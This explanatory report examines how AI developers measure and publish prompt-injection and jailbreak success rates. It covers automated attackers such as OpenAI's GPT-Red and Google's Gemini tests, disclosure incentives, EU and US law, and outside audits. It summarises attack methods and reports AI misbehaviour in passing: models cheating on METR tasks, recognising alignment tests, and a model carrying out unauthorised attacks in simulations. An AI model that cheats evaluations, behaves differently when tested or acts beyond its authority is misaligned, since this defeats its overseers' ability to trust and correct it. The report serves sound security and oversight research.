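In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. The original researchers may have reported their results honestly but stopped looking for successful attacks too early, and a company testing its own product can make the same mistake.

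A low self-reported attack success rate therefore shows how a defence did against the attacks its developer tried, and a more determined attacker may do much better. A high rate is easier to trust because, if the judge is sound, those attacks worked regardless of what a better attacker could do.

Shi and colleagues at Google first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then used the three methods described earlier to search for new injections against Gemini 2.5. The attacker's goal was to steal a passport number through the user's email or calendar.

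| Tool and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The fixed test covered different tools, so its 18% is not directly comparable with these figures. Still, Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only that test. They had included the email tool in Gemini's training against attacks but left out the calendar tool. On the calendar, TAP, the method that needs the least access, did almost as well as before. This suggests that some of what Gemini learned did not carry over to a new tool.

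Shi and colleagues summarise the improvement as an average reduction of about 47%. The figures in the table fall by an average of 47 percentage points, which is more than half of their original level. This average includes a drop of 5 points and one of almost 99, so it is a poor guide to any particular attack.

Adaptive attacks don't always do better than fixed ones. In an earlier test of eight defences against three attack methods, the adaptive attack equalled or beat the fixed one in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight cases, the defence may have disrupted the search without making the model much safer. A developer should run both kinds of test and give most weight to the higher attack success rate.

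Adding a simple warning to the prompt, which told the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success against Gemini 2.5 on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the warning could interfere when a user wants Gemini to share private data with someone they trust.

### The least a reader needs to know

To interpret a published attack success rate, a reader needs answers to at least these questions:

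- What could the attacker see, change and query, and did it search for attacks against the finished model with its safeguards on?
- What counted as a success, and how often does the judge get this wrong?
- Is the rate a share of attempts, attacks or scenarios, and how many attempts did the attacker make at each scenario?
- How did another model, or the same model without the defence, do on the same test?
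- How much ordinary work can the defended model still do?

A company could answer all of these in a short paragraph. For the office worker's email assistant, it might report that an attacker who could send one email, and test 200 drafts for each mailbox on the finished product, obtained the budget file from 6 of 100 test mailboxes. Twenty of the 20,000 drafts (0.1%) worked. The same attacker obtained the file from 40 mailboxes with the previous version. A program checked whether the file arrived, and staff found no errors in a sample of its decisions. The new version completed 97% of ordinary requests, compared with 98% before.

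A customer who saw only the 0.1% figure might think the assistant was safe enough to leave alone with confidential files. The full paragraph would show a large improvement with little downside, but also that a patient attacker could still get the file from about one mailbox in 17. Of the four accounts in the table, Anthropic's comes closest to this standard.

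## Why companies publish and why they withhold

Any of these companies could publish the few details that readers need to interpret an attack success rate. Companies often explain why they built an automated attacker, but seldom why they published an account of it or left out a particular result. Readers mostly have to infer those motives from what the companies did.

### Reasons for publishing

The reason companies give most openly for publishing is shared defence. Microsoft released PyRIT so that other engineers could look for risks in their own systems, and Anthropic described its early red teaming in the hope that the field would develop shared norms. The stated reason fits both cases because other people could use what the company released. It fits Amazon's post on ATA less well because Amazon published results but nothing readers could run.

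Customer trust is probably the strongest commercial motive for publishing, though companies rarely state it. People who are afraid to let an agent into their mailbox have little use for it. OpenAI announced GPT-Red about a week after it released GPT-5.6, and its researchers gave interviews for *Meet GPT-Red*, an MIT Technology Review exclusive published the same day as the announcement. In both the announcement and the article, OpenAI used GPT-Red to support its claim that GPT-5.6 was its most robust model so far.

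Companies also want credit for discoveries, as the dispute over the fake chain-of-thought attack suggests. After the exclusive appeared, researchers outside OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that they had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. Their work was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find weaknesses in one of its openly released models. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the hackathon. It then updated its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work.

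OpenAI's reply doesn't settle who was first. The researchers may well have submitted their entry before they blogged about it, so GPT-Red could have come before the blog post but after the entry.

Companies probably also publish to stay in good standing with regulators. In SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company with a detailed system card can argue that it reports better than those developers. The card also saves the company work, because California accepts it as the report the law requires.

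The evidence that companies publish to recruit researchers is weaker. The GPT-Red paper names its 18 authors and describes the project as the largest safety training run ever documented, which could attract researchers who want to work at that scale. But OpenAI does not mention hiring in the paper or the post, and researchers have other reasons to put their names on their work.

### Reasons for withholding

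In its July post, OpenAI writes that it deliberately trained malicious capabilities into GPT-Red and keeps the model internal, separate from its released models, so that hostile users cannot get hold of those capabilities. In the press, Constantin (2026) went further in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writing that OpenAI considers the model "too dangerous to let anyone else near it", though OpenAI's post does not use that wording.

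The concern about misuse is reasonable. One of GPT-Red's creators told MIT Technology Review that the model is extremely persistent once it has discovered an attack and very good at finding the most effective version. OpenAI also gives it attacks that people have found and asks it for all the variations. A criminal with a copy of GPT-Red could do the same with a single leaked attack.

OpenAI seems much less worried about revealing the method. Its researchers said they had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with enormous computing resources, and that copying it would not be trivial. That difficulty may stop criminals, but Google and Anthropic have the money and staff to try. OpenAI withheld the training environments and the reward formulas, which would probably be among the most useful parts to a rival, though it has not given competition as a reason for withholding anything.

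Companies also withhold individual attacks to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI gave this reason in 2024, when it warned about exposing little-known jailbreaks. It is a much weaker reason to withhold success rates. An attacker might learn from Anthropic's tables that one kind of agent is easier to attack than another, but would still have to find an attack that works.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to document as a motive, because a company that has it has good reason not to admit it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had CrowdStrike work for its lawyers and kept the right to remove non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood. Both are normal precautions for a company that might be sued. Google confirmed its own case only after a newspaper had reported it, which could equally have come from fear of legal trouble or a wish to avoid embarrassment.

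### Does the risk of misuse justify withholding everything else?

OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-Red applies to only some of its test data. Attacks that still work on GPT-5.6 are dangerous in much the same way as GPT-Red, on a smaller scale. Attacks that GPT-5.6 resists may still work on older models or other companies' models.

Even so, Wallace and colleagues printed attacks that had worked on GPT-5.5, less than three months after OpenAI published that model's system card. They used these examples to show how GPT-5.6 had improved. OpenAI evidently thinks it can safely publish some attacks once it has a model that resists them, so it could release a larger set under the same condition.

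Publishing the test tasks without the attacks would be safer still, since a criminal would learn little from them. But developers could train on published tasks and make the test useless. OpenAI could avoid this by releasing tasks it no longer uses, or by sharing current ones with only a few evaluators.

OpenAI has not published the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually broke GPT-5.6, the results of its over-refusal tests, or how it arrived at the 13% figure for human attackers. The risk of misuse does not explain these omissions, because none of this information would help anyone write an attack.

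The argument is also a weak reason to deny access to vetted evaluators. They would not need a copy of GPT-Red, because OpenAI could run it on its own computers, let them choose the tasks and the defender, and show them the results. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to transcripts from a real attack, which were arguably more sensitive. OpenAI does not discuss access for evaluators in the GPT-Red post.

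Some risks would remain, since an evaluator could leak an attack or tell a competitor what it had learned. Gray Swan, for instance, is well qualified to test GPT-Red but also works with Anthropic. These risks justify choosing evaluators carefully and limiting what they can take away, but not refusing everyone.

Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's results looked very promising, but that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. If outside evaluators had access to GPT-Red, they could find out by looking for tasks on which it does badly and people do well.

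### Why silence should look suspicious

Economists have an argument that companies should end up disclosing their results even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman made it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose four firms sell email assistants, and the true failure rates under attack are 2%, 20%, 30% and 36%. Each firm knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the four rates but not which firm has which, and they prefer the assistant with the lowest rate. At first they assume that a silent firm is average:

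(2 + 20 + 30 + 36) / 4 = 22%

The firms at 2% and 20% are better than this, so they disclose. Buyers now know that a silent firm has a rate of either 30% or 36%, so they revise their estimate to the average, 33%. The firm at 30% therefore gains by disclosing too. Only the firm at 36% is left, so buyers can infer its rate even if it stays silent.

In general, a firm discloses its rate when that rate is lower than the average buyers expect of firms that don't disclose. Each such disclosure raises the expected average for the remaining firms, which gives the next firm a reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

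If the argument held for AI companies, customers could treat a missing attack success rate as a sign of a bad one. Anthropic's behaviour partly fits, since it published a benchmark comparison in which its own models did best. But it also chose to publish the unflattering result of its revised browser test. The argument also depends on assumptions that often fail in this market.

### When disclosure is costly

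Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that even a small cost of disclosure can stop the process partway. Suppose disclosing harms a firm as much as a failure rate 5 percentage points higher would. A firm then discloses only if *r* + 5 is lower than *m*.

The firm at 2% still discloses, because disclosure leaves it with the equivalent of a 7% rate, which is better than the 22% average. The firm at 20% stays silent at first, because disclosure would leave it with the equivalent of a 25% rate. But once the firm at 2% has disclosed, the remaining three average about 28.7%, so the firm at 20% discloses too. The last two firms, at 30% and 36%, average 33%. The firm at 30% stays silent because disclosure would leave it with the equivalent of a 35% rate, which is worse than that average.

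Buyers can no longer tell these two firms apart. They think the better one is worse than it is, and the worse one better.

AI companies have several reasons not to publish their results. Staff have to prepare them, rivals may learn from them, and journalists may quote a failure rate without its context. Willison criticized Anthropic over the rate it published for its browser extension, and companies that had published no rate avoided such criticism. A company that publishes nothing may therefore have a mediocre result that isn't worth the trouble of publishing, rather than a terrible one.

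### When buyers don't know whether a result exists

Buyers can treat silence as bad news only if they know the firm has something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when buyers do not know this.

Take eight firms, two at each of the four failure rates, and suppose that only one firm in each pair has tested its product. The tested firms at 2% and 20% disclose. The tested firms at 30% and 36% can hide among the four that have no result, whose average is 22%. The average for all six silent firms is:

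(4 × 22 + 30 + 36) / 6 = about 25.7%

The two firms with bad results look better than they are, so neither has a reason to disclose its results. The untested firms suffer because buyers suspect them of hiding something.

All the large developers test their models, but someone comparing AI companies does not know which tests each one ran or which rates it calculated. OpenAI left the entry for GPT-5.5 blank on one of its tests. The company may have got a disappointing result, or it may never have run that test on that model.

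### When buyers cannot check the claim

The argument fails completely if firms can lie without being caught. The firm at 36% can then announce 2%, so sensible buyers ignore every announcement, including the true ones.

Selective emphasis is probably a bigger problem than outright lying in companies' accounts of their automated attackers, because a company can mislead readers with true figures. In the July post, OpenAI highlighted Sol's very low failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections and left out its much higher rate on indirect ones. It told MIT Technology Review that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% on GPT-5. These figures are consistent because they come from different sets of attacks. But if each company can choose which test to emphasise, the best published figure may come from the company that searched hardest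 for a flattering test.

Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people were not sceptical enough about information that others had withheld. If buyers behave the same way, a company with a bad result can do fairly well by not publishing it.

A law can remove some of these obstacles by requiring every developer to run the same test and publish the result, and an audit can make the result more believable. Current laws do this only for a narrow set of extreme risks.

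### The EU's rules on adversarial testing

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to attack their own models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks.

This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission misleading information.

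A developer may have to document a test without having to publish it. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer reports on its model to the EU's AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

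Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Jailbreaks matter for several of these, since a safeguard against weapons advice is little use if anyone can bypass it. Prompt injection matters only where it could lead to one of the systemic risks.

A separate part of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to withstand inputs designed to make them fail. Those inputs could include prompt injection, but the requirement would not normally cover an office worker's email assistant. The EU has postponed the requirement to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

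### The US state laws

| Law | In force | Main duty | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Similar to California's | Required every year |
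| California SB 813 | January 1, 2027 | None for developers | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | January 1, 2027, under the state's default rule | Sets up a register of AI auditors | Standards for auditors |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when they release a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

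A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which are much the same reasons companies have for withholding information voluntarily. But a company that redacts its report must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI was under no such rule when it decided what to leave out of the GPT-Red paper.

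GPT-Red itself may fall under SB 53, because OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and the computing power used to train GPT-5.5 counts towards the law's threshold. However, a developer has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For a model used internally, the developer sends the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months, and the public cannot see the summary. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

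The law's definition of deployment also excludes access given mainly for evaluation. OpenAI could therefore let outside evaluators use GPT-Red without having to publish a report on it.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the New York and Illinois laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. Illinois was the first state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, give the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including its duty to follow its own safety framework. The act does not require the auditor to attack the model.

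Illinois also gives companies less time to report serious incidents, 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not count as a "critical safety incident" under either law. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

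Newsom signed California's two newer laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments clarifying that developers don't have to use these organisations. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates the register of auditors, with standards for independence and transparency.

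Congress may eventually replace this patchwork. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require model cards and independent audits under a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### Prompt injection is mostly outside these laws

Neither the California nor the Illinois act mentions prompt injection. If a planted email makes an assistant forward a budget file, the damage will almost never come close to $1 billion. A developer would have to report on prompt injections only if it assessed them as a possible cause of catastrophe. The self-replicating injections that OpenAI disclosed in September might qualify if they could make a huge number of agents steal money or attack other systems.

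Companies therefore probably published most of the attack success rates described so far voluntarily. OpenAI could leave its failure rates on indirect injections out of its next system card, and Anthropic could drop its tables on browser and coding agents, without breaking any of the state laws. The laws are more likely to cover jailbreak results, because a jailbreak could give someone expert help with a biological weapon. Even then, a company's summary might not include a success rate.

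The bans on false statements have the same limits. In California and Illinois, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These bans usually would not cover an exaggerated claim about how well an email assistant resists prompt injection.

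The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum in California is $1 million, reduced from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Illinois General Assembly records.

### The White House accord, the FTC and investors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what it calls "super intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and its reported terms do not include publishing attack success rates.

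US law has long banned deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that ban against voluntary claims as well as required ones. If a company advertised a misleading failure rate for its browser agent, the FTC could act even though SB 53 would not apply. In *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation on September 30. The investigation does not mean that the FTC has found wrongdoing. The agency can demand internal documents, so it could see test results that companies chose not to publish.

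Publicly traded companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, must also avoid misleading investors. Under rules adopted in 2023, they must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A private developer takes on these duties when it lists its shares. A large breach caused by a company's own agents could well be material, but an ordinary prompt injection score usually would not be. A company would take a much greater legal risk by telling investors its agents were secure when its own tests showed otherwise than by making no claim.

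## How far outsiders can check the claims

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Anyone with a paid ChatGPT account can attack Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this test, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red and nearly all of its attacks private. Outsiders can measure only how well Sol resists other attackers. A successful attack reveals a weakness in Sol but does not refute the 0.05% figure, because GPT-Red may not have tried that attack.

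The table lists the possible checks, starting with those that need the least access.

| Check | What an outsider needs | What it can settle about the 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the documents | The published documents | Whether OpenAI's statements about it agree |
| Attacking the public model | An account | Nothing directly |
| Rerunning a public benchmark | An account and the benchmark | Nothing directly |
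| Testing before release | An agreement with OpenAI | Whether Sol also resists skilled people with unusual access |
| Running GPT-Red or replaying its attacks | GPT-Red or a record of its attacks | Whether the rate is about right |
| Auditing logs and methods | Internal records and staff | Whether OpenAI counted correctly, and what it left out |

### Comparing the documents

Outsiders can find contradictions and gaps by comparing a company's documents, but they can't confirm a test result this way because the company wrote all of the documents.

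OpenAI's system card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 omits some results that readers would need to check its claims about prompt injection. OpenAI writes that Sol and Luna both do about as well as earlier models against known prompt injections, but the table has a score only for Sol. OpenAI also mentions stronger attacks through search and function calls but gives no results for them. It had published those results for the July version of Sol, which failed in 9% of cases. Readers therefore can't tell whether the August models are as strong as earlier ones, though the gaps don't show that they are weaker.

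Outsiders can also learn from the documents what a fair repetition would involve. Wallace and colleagues ran the models at roughly their high reasoning setting. They measured indirect injections without the safeguards that OpenAI's products add around the model, and they note that this inflates the attacks' success rate. For the August card, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings. Someone who attacks Sol in ChatGPT may face a different combination, so an attack may fail because of the extra safeguards or succeed because of a lower reasoning setting.

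Readers can check more when a second organisation has published its own account. The GPT-5.6 card includes OpenAI's summary of an evaluation by METR and a link to METR's full report, so anyone can compare the two.

### Attacking the public model

Suppose an outsider attacks Sol *n* times and never succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

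(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an outsider makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3%. A bound of 3.77%, OpenAI's figure for indirect injections, requires about 80 attempts with no successes, and a bound of 0.05% requires about 6,000. These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones the outsider used.

The email assistant challenge that Willison describes was this large, with about 2,000 people making 6,000 unsuccessful attempts. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate.

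However, the attempts were probably not independent. All the participants attacked the same assistant, and many may have tried similar tricks. If the 6,000 attempts were 60 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and rewording made no difference, the bound would be 3/60, or 5%. The challenge also can't show how the same model would do in a different assistant with other tools.

A claim is much easier for outsiders to refute if one counterexample is enough, which isn't the case for a claim about the average success of a private set of attacks. If a company says that nobody can find a universal jailbreak for its system, one working example proves it wrong, as participants showed in Anthropic's public challenge. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated way to search for such examples, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says generates universal jailbreaks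 against the best-defended systems.

### Rerunning a public benchmark

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game. Another laboratory can run the same attacks on the same version of the model and compare scores. A large gap would suggest an error by one of the laboratories, or a difference in settings that OpenAI should have disclosed.

A matching score would still be weak evidence of security. OpenAI writes in its July post on GPT-Red that its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. On OpenAI's test of known attacks through connected services, for example, GPT-5.5, Sol and Terra all scored 100%. Developers can also train on public attacks, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders usually can't find out whether they did.

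Newer attacks avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic found that attackers on the newer Gray Swan benchmark broke Sol within 15 attempts 20% of the time. This doesn't conflict with the 0.05% figure, because the attacks and the counting method were both different.

An independent laboratory could check the claims better by running the benchmark itself, with the same settings for every company's models. It would need access to the attacks, but the benchmark's owners have good reason to restrict that access. Publishing the attacks would help criminals, as well as developers who want a better score.

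### What government institutes have found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models and safeguards under voluntary arrangements with companies. In May 2025, when AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance.

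The institutes have found serious problems that the companies had missed. CAISI discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI's engineers at first thought existing security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. CyberScoop reports that the researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time.

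GPT-Red might well have missed this attack. Its threat model lets it alter one tool response or a few files, but this attack also exploited flaws in the software around the model. A model with a perfect score against GPT-Red could therefore still have been vulnerable.

Both institutes also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They found universal jailbreaks and ways of disguising forbidden requests, and Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response, according to Burges Salmon. The institutes could test whether successive versions had improved, which someone with only the finished product could not do.

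OpenAI's headline figure was the 700,000 GPU hours it spent searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but AISI's tests give a better idea of how secure the model was. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. The length of OpenAI's search was therefore not a reliable sign that few jailbreaks remained, at least for cybersecurity.

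AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. These purposes could conflict, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes what an institute publishes. So far AISI has been willing to publish unwelcome results. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

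### Which claims the testers were asked to check

Outside testers may check only part of a system card, even when the card lists many of them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists cybersecurity evaluations by both institutes and the security company Irregular. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that METR measured how long a software task Sol could complete, AISI looked for sabotage of safety research, and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, looked for scheming. The GPT-5.6 card's section on prompt injection contains only OpenAI's own tests.

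The testers' access also affected what they could conclude. AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so OpenAI warns against relying on some comparisons between the models. METR found so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its own measurement robust. Publishing such doubts is useful because it stops readers from putting too much weight on a precise-looking number.

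A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower rate could mean that Sol is less aware of tests or that its awareness is harder to see.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered whistleblowing, self-preservation, flattery of users, support for misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Anthropic ran these tests with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off.

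Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. However, Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

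VentureBeat instead lists o4-mini among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks. Both accounts may be right, because a model can be hard to trick and still agree to a harmful request made directly. Readers could form quite different views of o4-mini depending on which article they saw.

The exercise showed that competitors can test each other and publish critical results. It was also less circular than a company grading its own models, because neither company had trained its models against the other's private tests. But each company still chose which of its tests to run, and a company that expects to be tested in return may test its rival less harshly. The results also dated quickly. By the time they appeared, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better in several of the areas tested (OpenAI, 2025).

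A similar exercise with automated attackers would show how general GPT-5.6's resistance is, which OpenAI's own tests leave open. Anthropic could run its attackers on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could run GPT-Red on Claude. If GPT-5.6 did nearly as well against Anthropic's attackers as against GPT-Red, its resistance would look much more general. Each company could run its attacker against the other's public service, so neither would have to hand its attacker over.

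### Models that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested, with the safeguards in place at the time. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration issue. The public therefore had no outside confirmation that the released version was better than the one AISI had broken.

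The same problem affects the 0.05% figure, which OpenAI first published on July 15. The system card for the version of Sol that paying ChatGPT users received in August has no GPT-Red results.

Changes to a system can also make a good outside test impossible to repeat. If a researcher reports a jailbreak and OpenAI blocks it, a second researcher who tries it a week later will fail and can't tell whether it ever worked. Blocking it quickly is still right for users, but a company could let a few evaluators repeat the test by naming the tested version in its reports and giving them access to it, with its safeguards, for a year or so.

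### Running GPT-Red or replaying its attacks

OpenAI could settle much of the doubt about the 0.05% success rate by letting an evaluator run GPT-Red against the tested version of Sol. At that rate, 6,000 attempts should include about three successes. If the attempts were independent, ten or more successes would occur by chance only about once in 900 such tests, so that result would be strong evidence that the published rate was too low. The evaluator would need the same tasks, settings and grader, because changing any of them could change the rate.

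Replaying saved attacks would take fewer resources, but the evaluator would need GPT-Red's failed drafts as well as its finished attacks. OpenAI's 0.05% counts those drafts as attempts, so an evaluator who had only the finished attacks would probably get a higher rate even if OpenAI's figure was correct. A model's replies also vary from one run to the next, so an attack that succeeded once might fail when replayed.

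Outsiders already have eight of GPT-Red's attacks, which Wallace and colleagues say they chose at random to print in their paper. The paper shows GPT-5.6 resisting them. But these are indirect injections, so they don't bear on the 0.05% figure, and the printed versions are shortened. Even eight failures in a row would leave an upper bound of about 31% on the attacks' success rate.

Anthropic's results with Shade should be easier to check because Gray Swan owns the attacker. Another client could ask Gray Swan to run it on the same Claude model, but would also need the test scenarios and the version of Shade that Anthropic used.

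### Auditing logs and methods

An auditor would need to see OpenAI's records to find out whether the company had run other tests and left out the bad results, because running GPT-Red again would not reveal this. With enough access, an auditor could also find out how many tests OpenAI ran, which model versions it used, whether any test attacks had got into the training data, and how the grader determined success. METR and Redwood had access to some records like these when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

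Checking a very low attack success rate requires rereading many attempts. Suppose an auditor rereads 300 attempts that the grader marked as failures and finds no mistakes. By the same 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the attempts marked as failures could still be successes, so the true attack success rate could be about 1.05% instead of 0.05%. To rule out a rate of missed successes above 0.05%, the auditor would have to reread about 6,000 attempts. A program could help where success is easy to verify, such as when an attack succeeds if a secret PIN appears in the reply.

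The most developed proposal for regular audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief. Kahn (2026) reported its launch on January 15, 2026, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. In a paper published alongside the launch, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine internal systems and decision-making as well as released products. That would include an attacker like GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses but does not release.

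The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. The Decoder describes Level 1 as roughly today's practice of limited outside testing with restricted access, and Level 4 as strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline. If The Decoder's description is right, an audit at that level would do little to verify the 0.05% figure, since today's outside testers have not checked it. Recounting OpenAI's results from the original logs would require a higher-level audit.

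Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss two further reasons to audit the organisation as well as the model. One is that many risks come from how a company makes decisions. The other is what they call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could similarly tune a model to do well on the tests the developer expects. An auditor with access to the training records would be more likely to notice this than one with access only to the model.

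Auditors need to be both well informed and independent. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million, enough for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents their support as a sign that insiders want more accountability, and it may be, but an auditor funded this way should disclose which companies its donors work for. Public funding or a levy on all developers would reduce the problem, though companies might then try to influence whoever distributed the money.

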